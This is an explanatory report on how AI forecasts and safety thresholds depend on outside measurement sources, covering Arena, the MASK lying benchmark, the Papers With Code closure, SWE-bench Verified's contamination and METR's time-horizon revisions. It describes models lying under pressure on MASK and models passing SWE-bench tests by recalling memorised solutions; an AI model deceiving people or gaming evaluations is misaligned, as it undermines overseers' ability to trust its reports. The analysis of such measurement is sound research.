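# When the measurement source disappears or changes under AI forecasts and evaluations

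## How a forecast or a safety test depends on someone else's measurement

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI), and companies that test AI models for danger, often rely on a number that someone else publishes. It may be a model's place in a public ranking, its score on a test that outside researchers wrote, or an official statistic such as the unemployment rate. A forecaster gives a probability that the number will reach some value by some date. A company promises to hold a model back if the number passes a limit. Neither controls the publisher, who can close the page, change the method or make a mistake. The forecaster's question may then have no answer, or a wrong one, and the safety limit may no longer mean what the company intended.

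### Questions, rules and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding its answer. People or AI models respond with probabilities. An ordinary example from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*. Forecasters had to predict whose model would be first on 14 November 2025 on Chatbot Arena, or Arena, a public ranking of LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Under the resolution criteria, the answer was to be looked up on Arena, which made Arena the resolution source. The official decision on the answer, called the resolution, was "Google".

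Metaculus, another forecasting platform, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters accept in advance how a question will be resolved. The source's figure can itself be the answer. For example, Metaculus resolved a question about US jobless claims in July 2021 as 395 because the source had reported 395 thousand.

Once a question has an answer, forecasters get a score. A common one is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines as the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

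Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is a forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A single forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. The rule therefore rewards honest forecasts, provided that the recorded outcome is the real one. If the event happens but is recorded as not happening, the 70% forecast scores 0.49 instead of 0.09, and the formula has no term that accounts for the recording error.

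Other scoring rules penalize such mistakes differently. Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A wrong resolution therefore lowers a forecaster's score more if they were more confident in the correct outcome. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if right and −1.20 if wrong. If the question is resolved incorrectly, a forecaster who gave 99% to the correct outcome scores −4.6, and one who gave it 100% scores minus infinity.

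### Benchmarks, leaderboards and graders

Many questions about AI are answered using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A leaderboard ranks models by their results. The maintainer is the person or organisation that keeps the benchmark or leaderboard running and correct. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the answers.

Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes, without fixed tasks or an answer key. Visitors send a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the response they prefer (Willison, 2025). The votes produce an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 10 points above another wins about 51.4% of the time, so a model can rank first even if voters prefer it only very slightly to the next one.

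*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a more conventional test, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. Each example centres on a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The model then responds three times to neutral prompts about the same fact, which shows what it says without pressure. A second language model, the grader, identifies which version of the fact each reply asserts, and a program compares them. The example counts as a lie if the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, but evasions do not count.

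The grader is also a measuring tool, and it makes errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their automated pipeline agreed with those labels 86.4% of the time.

### From the event to the score

Someone who asks which company leads in AI wants to know whose model is best. Arena measures only which answers its visitors prefer on the prompts they submit, so a model can improve a good deal at chemistry without moving up in the ranking. This gap between what people want to forecast and what the source measures exists even when the source is working as intended.

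The maintainer's choices also affect the number. Willison relays complaints from researchers that Arena entered a few companies' models, notably Google's and OpenAI's, in far more contests than others, and that it retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Arena defended its policy. Whoever is right, anyone forecasting an Arena result also has to predict how Arena will run its contests.

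A forecast can also depend on the layout of the source's web page. In May 2025, while its question was still open, Good Judgment Open had to add a note that Arena had changed the layout of its site and that the "Text Arena" table would now be used to resolve the question. Even within a single table, a model's score depends on whether Arena's "style control" setting, which corrects for things like length and formatting, is turned on. A rule that names only the website doesn't settle which score to use.

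Someone has to read the page and decide how the question resolves, and at Metaculus only administrators can do this. They mark a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. They mark it Annulled if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions failed or its rules don't cover what happened. Neither outcome produces a score. According to Metaculus, one assumption that question writers often leave unstated is that a source will keep its method.

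AI systems now resolve forecasting questions too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of an AI agent look up the answers to 1,499 questions on the web, with a different model deciding when the three disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand and found two with the wrong answer and two more that had been answered but should not have been. In all, three of the 100 should have been annulled, each because the data were unavailable. The first three agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499. They tended to accept search-engine snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Such a resolver can hide a broken source by returning a confident answer where a careful person would have found none.

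Forecasters who know that questions are sometimes resolved incorrectly have a reason to adjust their forecasts to predict the recorded answer instead of the event itself. Suppose one resolution in 20 is wrong. An event with a 70% chance of happening then has a 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% chance of being recorded as "Yes", so a forecast of 68% has the best expected score.

### Two readings of the same question

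Metaculus distinguishes between two kinds of questions that name a source. Some are about what the source itself does or publishes, such as how many votes a candidate wins "according to the Electoral College", where the Electoral College's count is the fact at issue. Others are about the truth, and the source is an acceptable approximation of it. Metaculus's example is the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the deaths would have occurred whether or not the agency counted them. Metaculus concedes that in many cases the wording doesn't make clear which kind of question it is.

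Both readings give the same answer until the source fails. Two contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, show how they then differ. Both contracts run to the end of 2026 and take their answer from Arena. In *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the company at the top of Arena's ranking wins, and Polymarket will use another source if Arena becomes permanently unavailable. In *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the answer is "Yes" if any model reaches a stated score, but "No" if Arena becomes permanently unavailable.

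If Arena shut for good in mid-December, before any model had reached the score, the first contract's question would still apply, because Arena is only a stand-in for the truth about who has the best model. Traders would face some doubt about the outcome, since the rules do not name the substitute and another ranking might have a different leader. The second contract is about the Arena score itself, so everyone holding "Yes" would lose, even though no model had become worse and one might have been a day away from reaching the score.

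A forecast therefore needs to account from the start for how the contract resolves if Arena closes. Say a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model reaches the score if Arena stays open and a 10% chance that Arena closes first, and treats the two as independent. Under the contract as written, which automatically resolves to "No" if Arena closes, the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If Polymarket had promised to use an equivalent ranking instead, the probability would be 80%, with no change in expected AI progress.

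### A safety threshold has the same structure

Companies that build advanced AI models publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve such companies. They share the concept of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company must add safeguards. To apply a threshold, someone has to measure the model's ability, so the rule becomes "if the model scores above X on test Y, do Z".

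xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, gave an unusually clear example in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It would deploy a model only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The limit concerns a tendency to lie rather than an ability, but the form is the same, and each part has a counterpart in the Arena question:

| Link | Arena question | MASK threshold |
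|---|---|---|
| Event of interest | One company has the best model | A model deceives people in ways that could contribute to a loss of control |
| Instrument | Visitors' votes between anonymous answers | Prompts that press a model to lie, and a grader |
| Maintainer | Arena | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Page | Text leaderboard on a set date | The developer's own report on the model |
| Who decides | The forecasting platform | The developer |
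| Consequence | A score for each forecaster | Release, or no release |

Forecasts and safety tests differ most in who decides. A forecasting platform usually has no stake in the answer, but a developer runs the safety test on its own product, publishes the result, applies the rule and can rewrite it.

A small measurement error can determine whether a model passes a safety test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a report on a new model's test results, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before answering, against a limit of 0.50. The company described the test as 1,000 questions, so about ten more dishonest answers would have put the model at the limit. If those questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, the standard error of the rate is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the distance to the limit. A grader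 that misjudges one example in seven could also move the rate by more than a percentage point if its mistakes leaned one way. The result met the criterion as written, but it is weak evidence that the model's underlying dishonesty rate was below 0.50.

This limit can be read in the same two ways. As a rule about a published test, it requires only a MASK score below 50%. If it is instead a rule about danger, MASK is a proxy, and it matters how good a proxy it is. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If that is right, the threshold was weak from the beginning, and maintaining the benchmark perfectly would not have fixed it.

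A developer may also be unable to apply a threshold because the test behind it does not suit the system being tested. xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit on MASK scores in the version of its framework dated 30 December. The following April it released Grok 4.20, which can run as a single agent or as several agents together. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a MASK result for the single agent only, because the test has to override instructions that the cooperating agents need. The multi-agent mode therefore had no score to compare with the limit, and the rule had no provision for a missing score.

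### Four ways the measurement can fail

A measurement source can close because its maintainer runs out of money or loses interest, or an outside event can interrupt its work. A US government shutdown, for example, halted data collection for one of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had to annul.

A measurement's method can change while its name stays the same. Figures from before and after the change are then not comparable, which statisticians call a series break. METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, shifted when METR changed the tasks used to calculate it. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on what it called "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification, and reported a dishonesty rate of 0.27 next to 0.43 for the older Grok 4. xAI had already published the 0.43 figure in November, so the two numbers may come from different tests. It is impossible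 to tell from them how much of the fall is due to the model.

A test can become saturated, meaning that several models score so close to the end of its scale that it can hardly distinguish them. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, reports a lying rate of 0.67%, after the company again changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. A limit of 50% would not stop any model that scores so close to zero. By then, xAI (2026) had replaced the numerical limit in its framework with "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

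Finally, someone with a stake in the number can manipulate it. A developer could train a model on MASK's 1,000 public examples, so Ren and colleagues keep another 500 private to detect such overfitting. Arena collects votes from the public, so people who trade on its results can also vote.

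## Trackers and benchmarks that close or are withdrawn

From 2018 until its leaderboards went offline in July 2025, Papers With Code usually listed the best published result on an AI benchmark. The free website, started by Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, linked research papers to their code and gathered the papers' scores into leaderboards. Each leaderboard covered one combination of a task, a dataset and a metric, such as recognising objects in a particular set of photographs, measured by the percentage of correct labels. Researchers added results themselves, and the top row showed the state of the art, or best result so far. A forecasting question about almost any benchmark could therefore link to a table on the site.

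### The closure of Papers With Code

Facebook acquired Papers with Code in December 2019, when the site held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to the online education company Coursera. A few months later, Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* described it as a "free community-driven resource". Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a history of the closure, quotes a public promise made at the acquisition that the site would stay "neutral, open and free". Codesota runs a competing site, so it has an interest in stressing what was lost.

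Meta, formerly Facebook, shut Papers With Code on 24 and 25 July 2025 without warning. Codesota describes visitors getting "502 Bad Gateway" errors and garbled text, while messages to the maintainers went unanswered. On 25 July, Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site. The next day, the old address led to a page on GitHub, the code-sharing service, where Papers With Code had described its data. Hugging Face introduced Trending Papers on 28 July, and the old address soon led there instead, as *A Guide to Hugging Face’s Papers Page* confirms.

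Trending Papers instead ranks papers by how many GitHub users have recently starred their code, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025). A star is little more than a bookmark, and a paper can top the list without reporting a benchmark score.

The redirect also makes the failure harder for software to detect. A program that checks whether a question's link still works would have found a fault on 24 July, but not a week later, when the link opened a working page about AI research. A person looking for a score would see at once that the table was missing, but an AI resolver that checks its sources as loosely as the agents described earlier might not.

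### What the archive can answer

Papers With Code had published its data under a licence that let anyone outside Meta copy and reuse it. The download links on its GitHub page led to files on the site's own server, so the page was not an independent backup. If Meta had switched off the server before anyone copied the files, the links would have been useless.

Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a copy of the Papers with Code data from the end of July 2025. It includes about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 dataset entries, 8,730 methods, and the evaluation tables that contain the scores. Codesota says that 9,327 leaderboards went offline, but it counts only 79,817 links between papers and code, little more than a quarter of the number in the archive, so its figures may be old.

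The archive is probably good enough for a question about the best score on a benchmark by June 2025. A resolver can find the table, exclude papers that came out later and take the best remaining score. The archive is less reliable for a question about what the page showed on 30 June, because a researcher might have added a May paper's score in July or corrected an older one. According to Codesota's comparison of the two sites, Papers With Code dated its scores only partially. A resolver needs a dated snapshot of the page to settle that kind of question.

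The archive cannot be used to answer a question about December 2025 because nobody was adding results by then. A reader could easily mistake the last row in a frozen table for the current record.

### A revival with the same name

Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new Papers With Code in mid-May 2026, almost ten months after the original closed. Its address ends in .co instead of .com.

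The way results get onto PapersWithCode has changed. Niels Rogge uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and when someone submits a paper, AI adds its labels, code links and results. At the launch, Rogge was the only person verifying the results. Rogge started with prominent papers already known to hold records. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), Rogge reported about 3,000 evaluation results after the first week and planned to add more gradually, beginning with models that Hugging Face's software library supports.

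The new Papers With Code may not be the source that an older question named. The name and much of the purpose match, and Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026) calls the project a revival and says it should help people find the state of the art across AI. But the maintainer, the address, the contributors and the selection of papers are all different. Accepting the name as sufficient would also mean, oddly, that a question about the Papers With Code record at the end of 2025 would have had no source on its closing date, while the same question about the end of 2026 would appear to have one.

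Whether the revival helps resolve a question depends on which of the two readings from the previous section applies. If the question was about what the original site would publish, the revival can't be used to resolve it, because nobody knows which results the old contributors would have entered. One of the question's assumptions has failed, which is what Metaculus's "Annulled" label is for. If the question was about the true state of the art and Papers With Code was only a convenient source, the revival is useful evidence, though more so for some answers than for others.

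Suppose a question asks whether any model will score at least 90% on a benchmark where higher is better. If the revival correctly lists a 91%, the answer is "Yes", however many papers it has missed. If its highest score is 88%, the answer could still be "Yes", because it may have missed a paper that reports 90% or more. The original tracker was also incomplete, but it had far more contributors. A resolver can safely use the revival to find a paper that proves a "Yes", but should search elsewhere before deciding on "No".

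Questions about who is first are harder, since a single missing paper can change the answer. In the site's first week, Rogge also added support for several metrics on one leaderboard, so the speech recognition table now shows both error rate and speed. A question that asks only which model "leads" that table could have two answers.

Codesota, another successor, promises never to publish a number without a source. Wizwand, also a successor, built its first version from the old site's data. In February 2026, it began using a language model to judge which results are comparable, because papers often use the same dataset name for slightly different tests. Two sites that start from the same archive could therefore list different top results, so I would be wary of any rule that treated them as interchangeable.

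### Questions that linked to the old site

In 2023 a group of researchers compiled a long list of possible questions about the future of AI and recommended that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy use them in forecasting and research. Two of the questions link to the Papers With Code table for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. One is how long it will take for an open-source model to match GPT-4's "few shot" performance (its score when the prompt includes a few worked examples), and the other is when Google will release a model that outperforms GPT-4. Both were suggestions rather than live questions with an official resolution, and neither includes a rule for what to do if the table is missing.

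Both questions are about the date of a first event, so they are fairly easy to resolve without the live table. If the event happened while the table was still running, the archive should contain the paper that shows it. The wording is then a bigger problem than the missing page. The question about Google does not mention few-shot prompts, so a resolver would have to decide whether a score obtained in another way counts.

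A third question on the list is how much the best MMLU score will rise between 2023 and the end of 2027. No source is specified, but someone who took the starting figure from Papers With Code would now need another tracker for the final one. If the true record rises from 86% to 92%, but the second tracker misses the best paper and shows 90%, the measured increase is four points instead of six, even though both trackers reported real scores.

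The researchers considered that a source might disappear. For a question about AI reaching a high rank at the board game Go, they suggested using ranks from an online Go server, but noted that the server might no longer exist. They also made many questions depend on the best estimate of a "resolution council", a person or group named in advance to decide the outcome. The two questions that linked to Papers With Code had no such protection.

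### When a leading company stops using a benchmark

A benchmark can also lose much of its value as a source while all its pages stay online. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes every one of a set of tests it never sees. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the change has not broken anything else.

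The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the new version to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Other developers adopted the benchmark and routinely reported their scores when announcing new models.

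On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.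 The remaining seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, but the 82 flawed problems are still 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest achievable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Forecasters asked when a model would reach 90% would then, in effect, have been predicting when a model would pass tests that reject correct answers.

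Models can pass such tests if they remember the original solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model drew on the software's release notes to recall a setting that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly request. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by six points in the previous six months. Memory could account for a rise of that size, but the comparison doesn't prove that it accounts for all of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the 31 too, and some solutions may have been lucky guesses.

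OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. This is good evidence that models from several companies were contaminated, but weaker evidence of how much each score was inflated, since OpenAI published examples but no estimate of the effect.

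SWE-bench Verified is still available, and the research group Epoch AI still publishes results for it, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own systems. A model that solved 400 of the 500 would score 80% on the full set and between 79.3% and 82.6% on Epoch AI's, depending on how many of the 16 missing problems it had solved. A resolver who substituted Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's would have to accept that difference.

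The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether any developer will report a score above some threshold. She thinks OpenAI's next model has a 30% chance of being able to score that high, and that there is a 40% chance at least one other developer's model can. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one model can is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. If OpenAI reports nothing and nobody else tests its model, the probability of a recorded "Yes" falls to 40%.

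OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. It called Pro "not perfect" but found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. Pro scores can't simply replace Verified scores in a forecasting question, because the problems are different and a model that scores 80% on one benchmark may not score 80% on the other.

### Which losses an archive can repair

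These cases involve different kinds of loss, and a saved copy helps with only some of them:

| Loss | What is missing | Can an archive repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Page gone | The address no longer shows the ranking | Yes, for any date on which someone saved the page |
| Data gone | Nobody outside has the results or the test problems | No, unless someone copied them beforehand |
| Updates stopped | New results | Only for questions about earlier dates |
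| Participants gone | Results from developers that used to report | No, but outsiders can run a public test on any model they can use |

Papers With Code lost its page and its updates together, but its data survived because they were public. Many benchmarks keep their problems secret to avoid the contamination that affected SWE-bench Verified. After the audit, OpenAI recommended investing in privately written tests and pointed to its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. Keeping tasks private reduces contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from saving a copy or continuing the measurement if the maintainer stops. MASK, the test of lying discussed earlier, has both public and private examples. If its maintainers withdrew it, anyone with a copy of the public examples could still run them, but only the maintainers could use the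 private ones. An archive also can't help if nobody collected the data, as happens when a government shutdown interrupts an official survey.

A public archive depends on its host. Hugging Face holds both the saved Papers With Code data and the revival, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion. The deal is no sign that either will close, but Papers With Code lasted five and a half years after its own acquisition, which is shorter than the horizon of many forecasting questions about AI. Keeping a second copy with an unrelated host would cost very little.

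It is easy to miss that a tracker has stopped updating because the page may look normal and show no error message. Codesota claims that the tables on Papers With Code became unreliable in the site's later years. If so, some questions that used them may have resolved incorrectly before July 2025.

The loss of participants can distort a question even if its author planned for it. The 2023 list includes a question about when AI will reach the maximum score on half of the benchmarks on the leaderboards of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. The researchers suggested leaving out any benchmark without a new entry for two years. Suppose AI has reached the maximum on eight of 20 benchmarks, or 40%. If four of the unsolved ones then go two years without an entry, the share becomes eight of 16, and the question resolves "Yes" even though no AI system has improved. If four of the solved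 ones drop out instead, which seems at least as likely, the share falls to four of 16, or 25%.

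## How METR's time-horizon figures changed when the tasks changed

METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025, and many forecasts of AI progress now rely on it. The figure is a useful test case because METR actively maintains it and explains its changes publicly. Even so, the figures for unchanged AI models moved each time METR changed the tasks, the testing software or the statistics.

### From task times to a horizon

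METR publishes its current figures on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. If several succeed at a task, the task's length is the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

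An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones, to the success rates plotted against the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, this probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

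For a model with a horizon (h) of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6, the formula gives a 70% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon, calculated from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β), is 12 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster. Success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all came out the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined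 the odds of success. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. Replacing a few tasks that GPT-5 always solves with a few it never solves would lower its horizon even if the model stayed the same.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of its measure, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had data on how long people took for only five of these and used estimates for the others. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

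METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 figures. Some of the others were no longer public, some would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend.

The results for seven of the models that METR listed, in minutes, were:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH1.1 ÷ TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
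| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Suppose a forecasting question asked "Is GPT-5's time horizon above three hours?" and named METR as its resolution source. The answer would have been "No" under TH1 and "Yes" under TH1.1. Neither estimate settles whether GPT-5's horizon is actually above three hours (180 minutes), because METR's 95% confidence intervals include that value in both versions, running from 68 to 281 minutes under TH1 and from 117 to 480 under TH1.1. If uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, the chance of a horizon above three hours rose from roughly 23% to 68%, a smaller change than the recorded answer's move from 0 to 1.

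Someone resolving the question could also have found both answers on one page. In August 2026, the graph on METR's page used TH1.1, but the FAQ below it still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is within a minute of the TH1 figure.

METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance, and relatively little to the software. It ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. These differences are large, but the interval for Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes, and a task-by-task comparison found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly identical horizons for all three models tested. The evidence supports METR's view of the average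 effect, but the software could still have noticeably changed a single model's figure.

### What happened to the growth rate

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so measured progress between them became faster. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 under TH1 and 59 times under TH1.1.

METR summarises progress as a doubling time, the number of days the best models' horizon takes to double. A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year:

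| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with some TH1 figures) | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10.2 times | 17.4 times |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, which is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The difference in growth is larger. The horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 a year under TH1 and 6.9 under TH1.1, which over two years compounds to 21 and 48. A forecaster who extended the post-2023 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025 would have predicted that the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in March 2028 under TH1, or September 2027 under TH1.1.

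The TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems because, as METR points out, the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks. The two trends are also based on somewhat different sets of models, since TH1.1 covers fewer.

METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is a reasonable choice for a research group, but it changed the quantity that people with open forecasts were predicting.

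### Why no single factor converts old figures to new ones

Statistical agencies that change their methods often publish both series for an overlapping period so that users can work out a conversion factor. No single factor works for the models in the table because the ratio between the old and new figures varies by model. Multiplying the 1106 version's 8.5 minutes by GPT-5's ratio of 1.55 would give 13 minutes, but the measured TH1.1 figure is 3.6 minutes.

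Converting a model's TH1 horizon to TH1.1 with a similar model's ratio doesn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a TH1 horizon of 122 minutes and no TH1.1 figure in METR's January comparison. The ratio for o3, which is a little weaker, gives 157 minutes. The ratio for GPT-5, which is a little stronger, gives 189, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 135. A question about whether Sonnet 4.5's horizon exceeds two and a half hours would resolve yes with the o3 or GPT-5 ratio and no with the Opus 4.5 ratio.

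GPT-4's large fall may partly reflect how difficulty varies with task length in the suite. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the 228 tasks and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a 20-minute task in the suite is on average hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. GPT-4's horizon fell 57% within that range, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so the fall may correspond to a much smaller change in measured ability.

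Nguyen and Fithian also conclude from this result that going from 3 to 30 minutes on METR's chart is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version, and some of their horizons for models in the 2-to-15-minute range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

They also estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but be somewhat off in the minutes it assigns. That error would matter little for judging whether AI progress is speeding up, but a great deal for a question that depends on a 15-minute threshold.

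### The stitched trend

METR still wanted a trend that reached back to 2019, but it had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It therefore added those models' TH1 figures to the TH1.1 figures and fitted a single line. This "stitched" trend has the same doubling time as the original, 196 days, but the points fit the line slightly less well.

The agreement is partly due to the length of the period. Early 2019 to late 2025 spans about 12 or 13 doublings of 196 days each, so if the change of tasks shifted the figures at one end by a factor of two, it would add or remove only one doubling. From 2023, the same shift would be one doubling out of about six, which is why the shorter trend moved so much more.

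Stitching also assumes that the three early models would have scored about the same on the new tasks. METR didn't rescale their scores, and the horizons of both versions of GPT-4, the next models in the series, fell by between a third and a little over half on the new tasks. If GPT-3.5's horizon would have fallen as much, the stitched line understates the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This hardly affects the long-run average, but a question about how far the horizon rose between those two models should use two figures from the same version of the task suite.

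### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit was supposed to make the observed results as likely as possible, but the software also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β, which made the curves slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds on most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflated the model's horizon. METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

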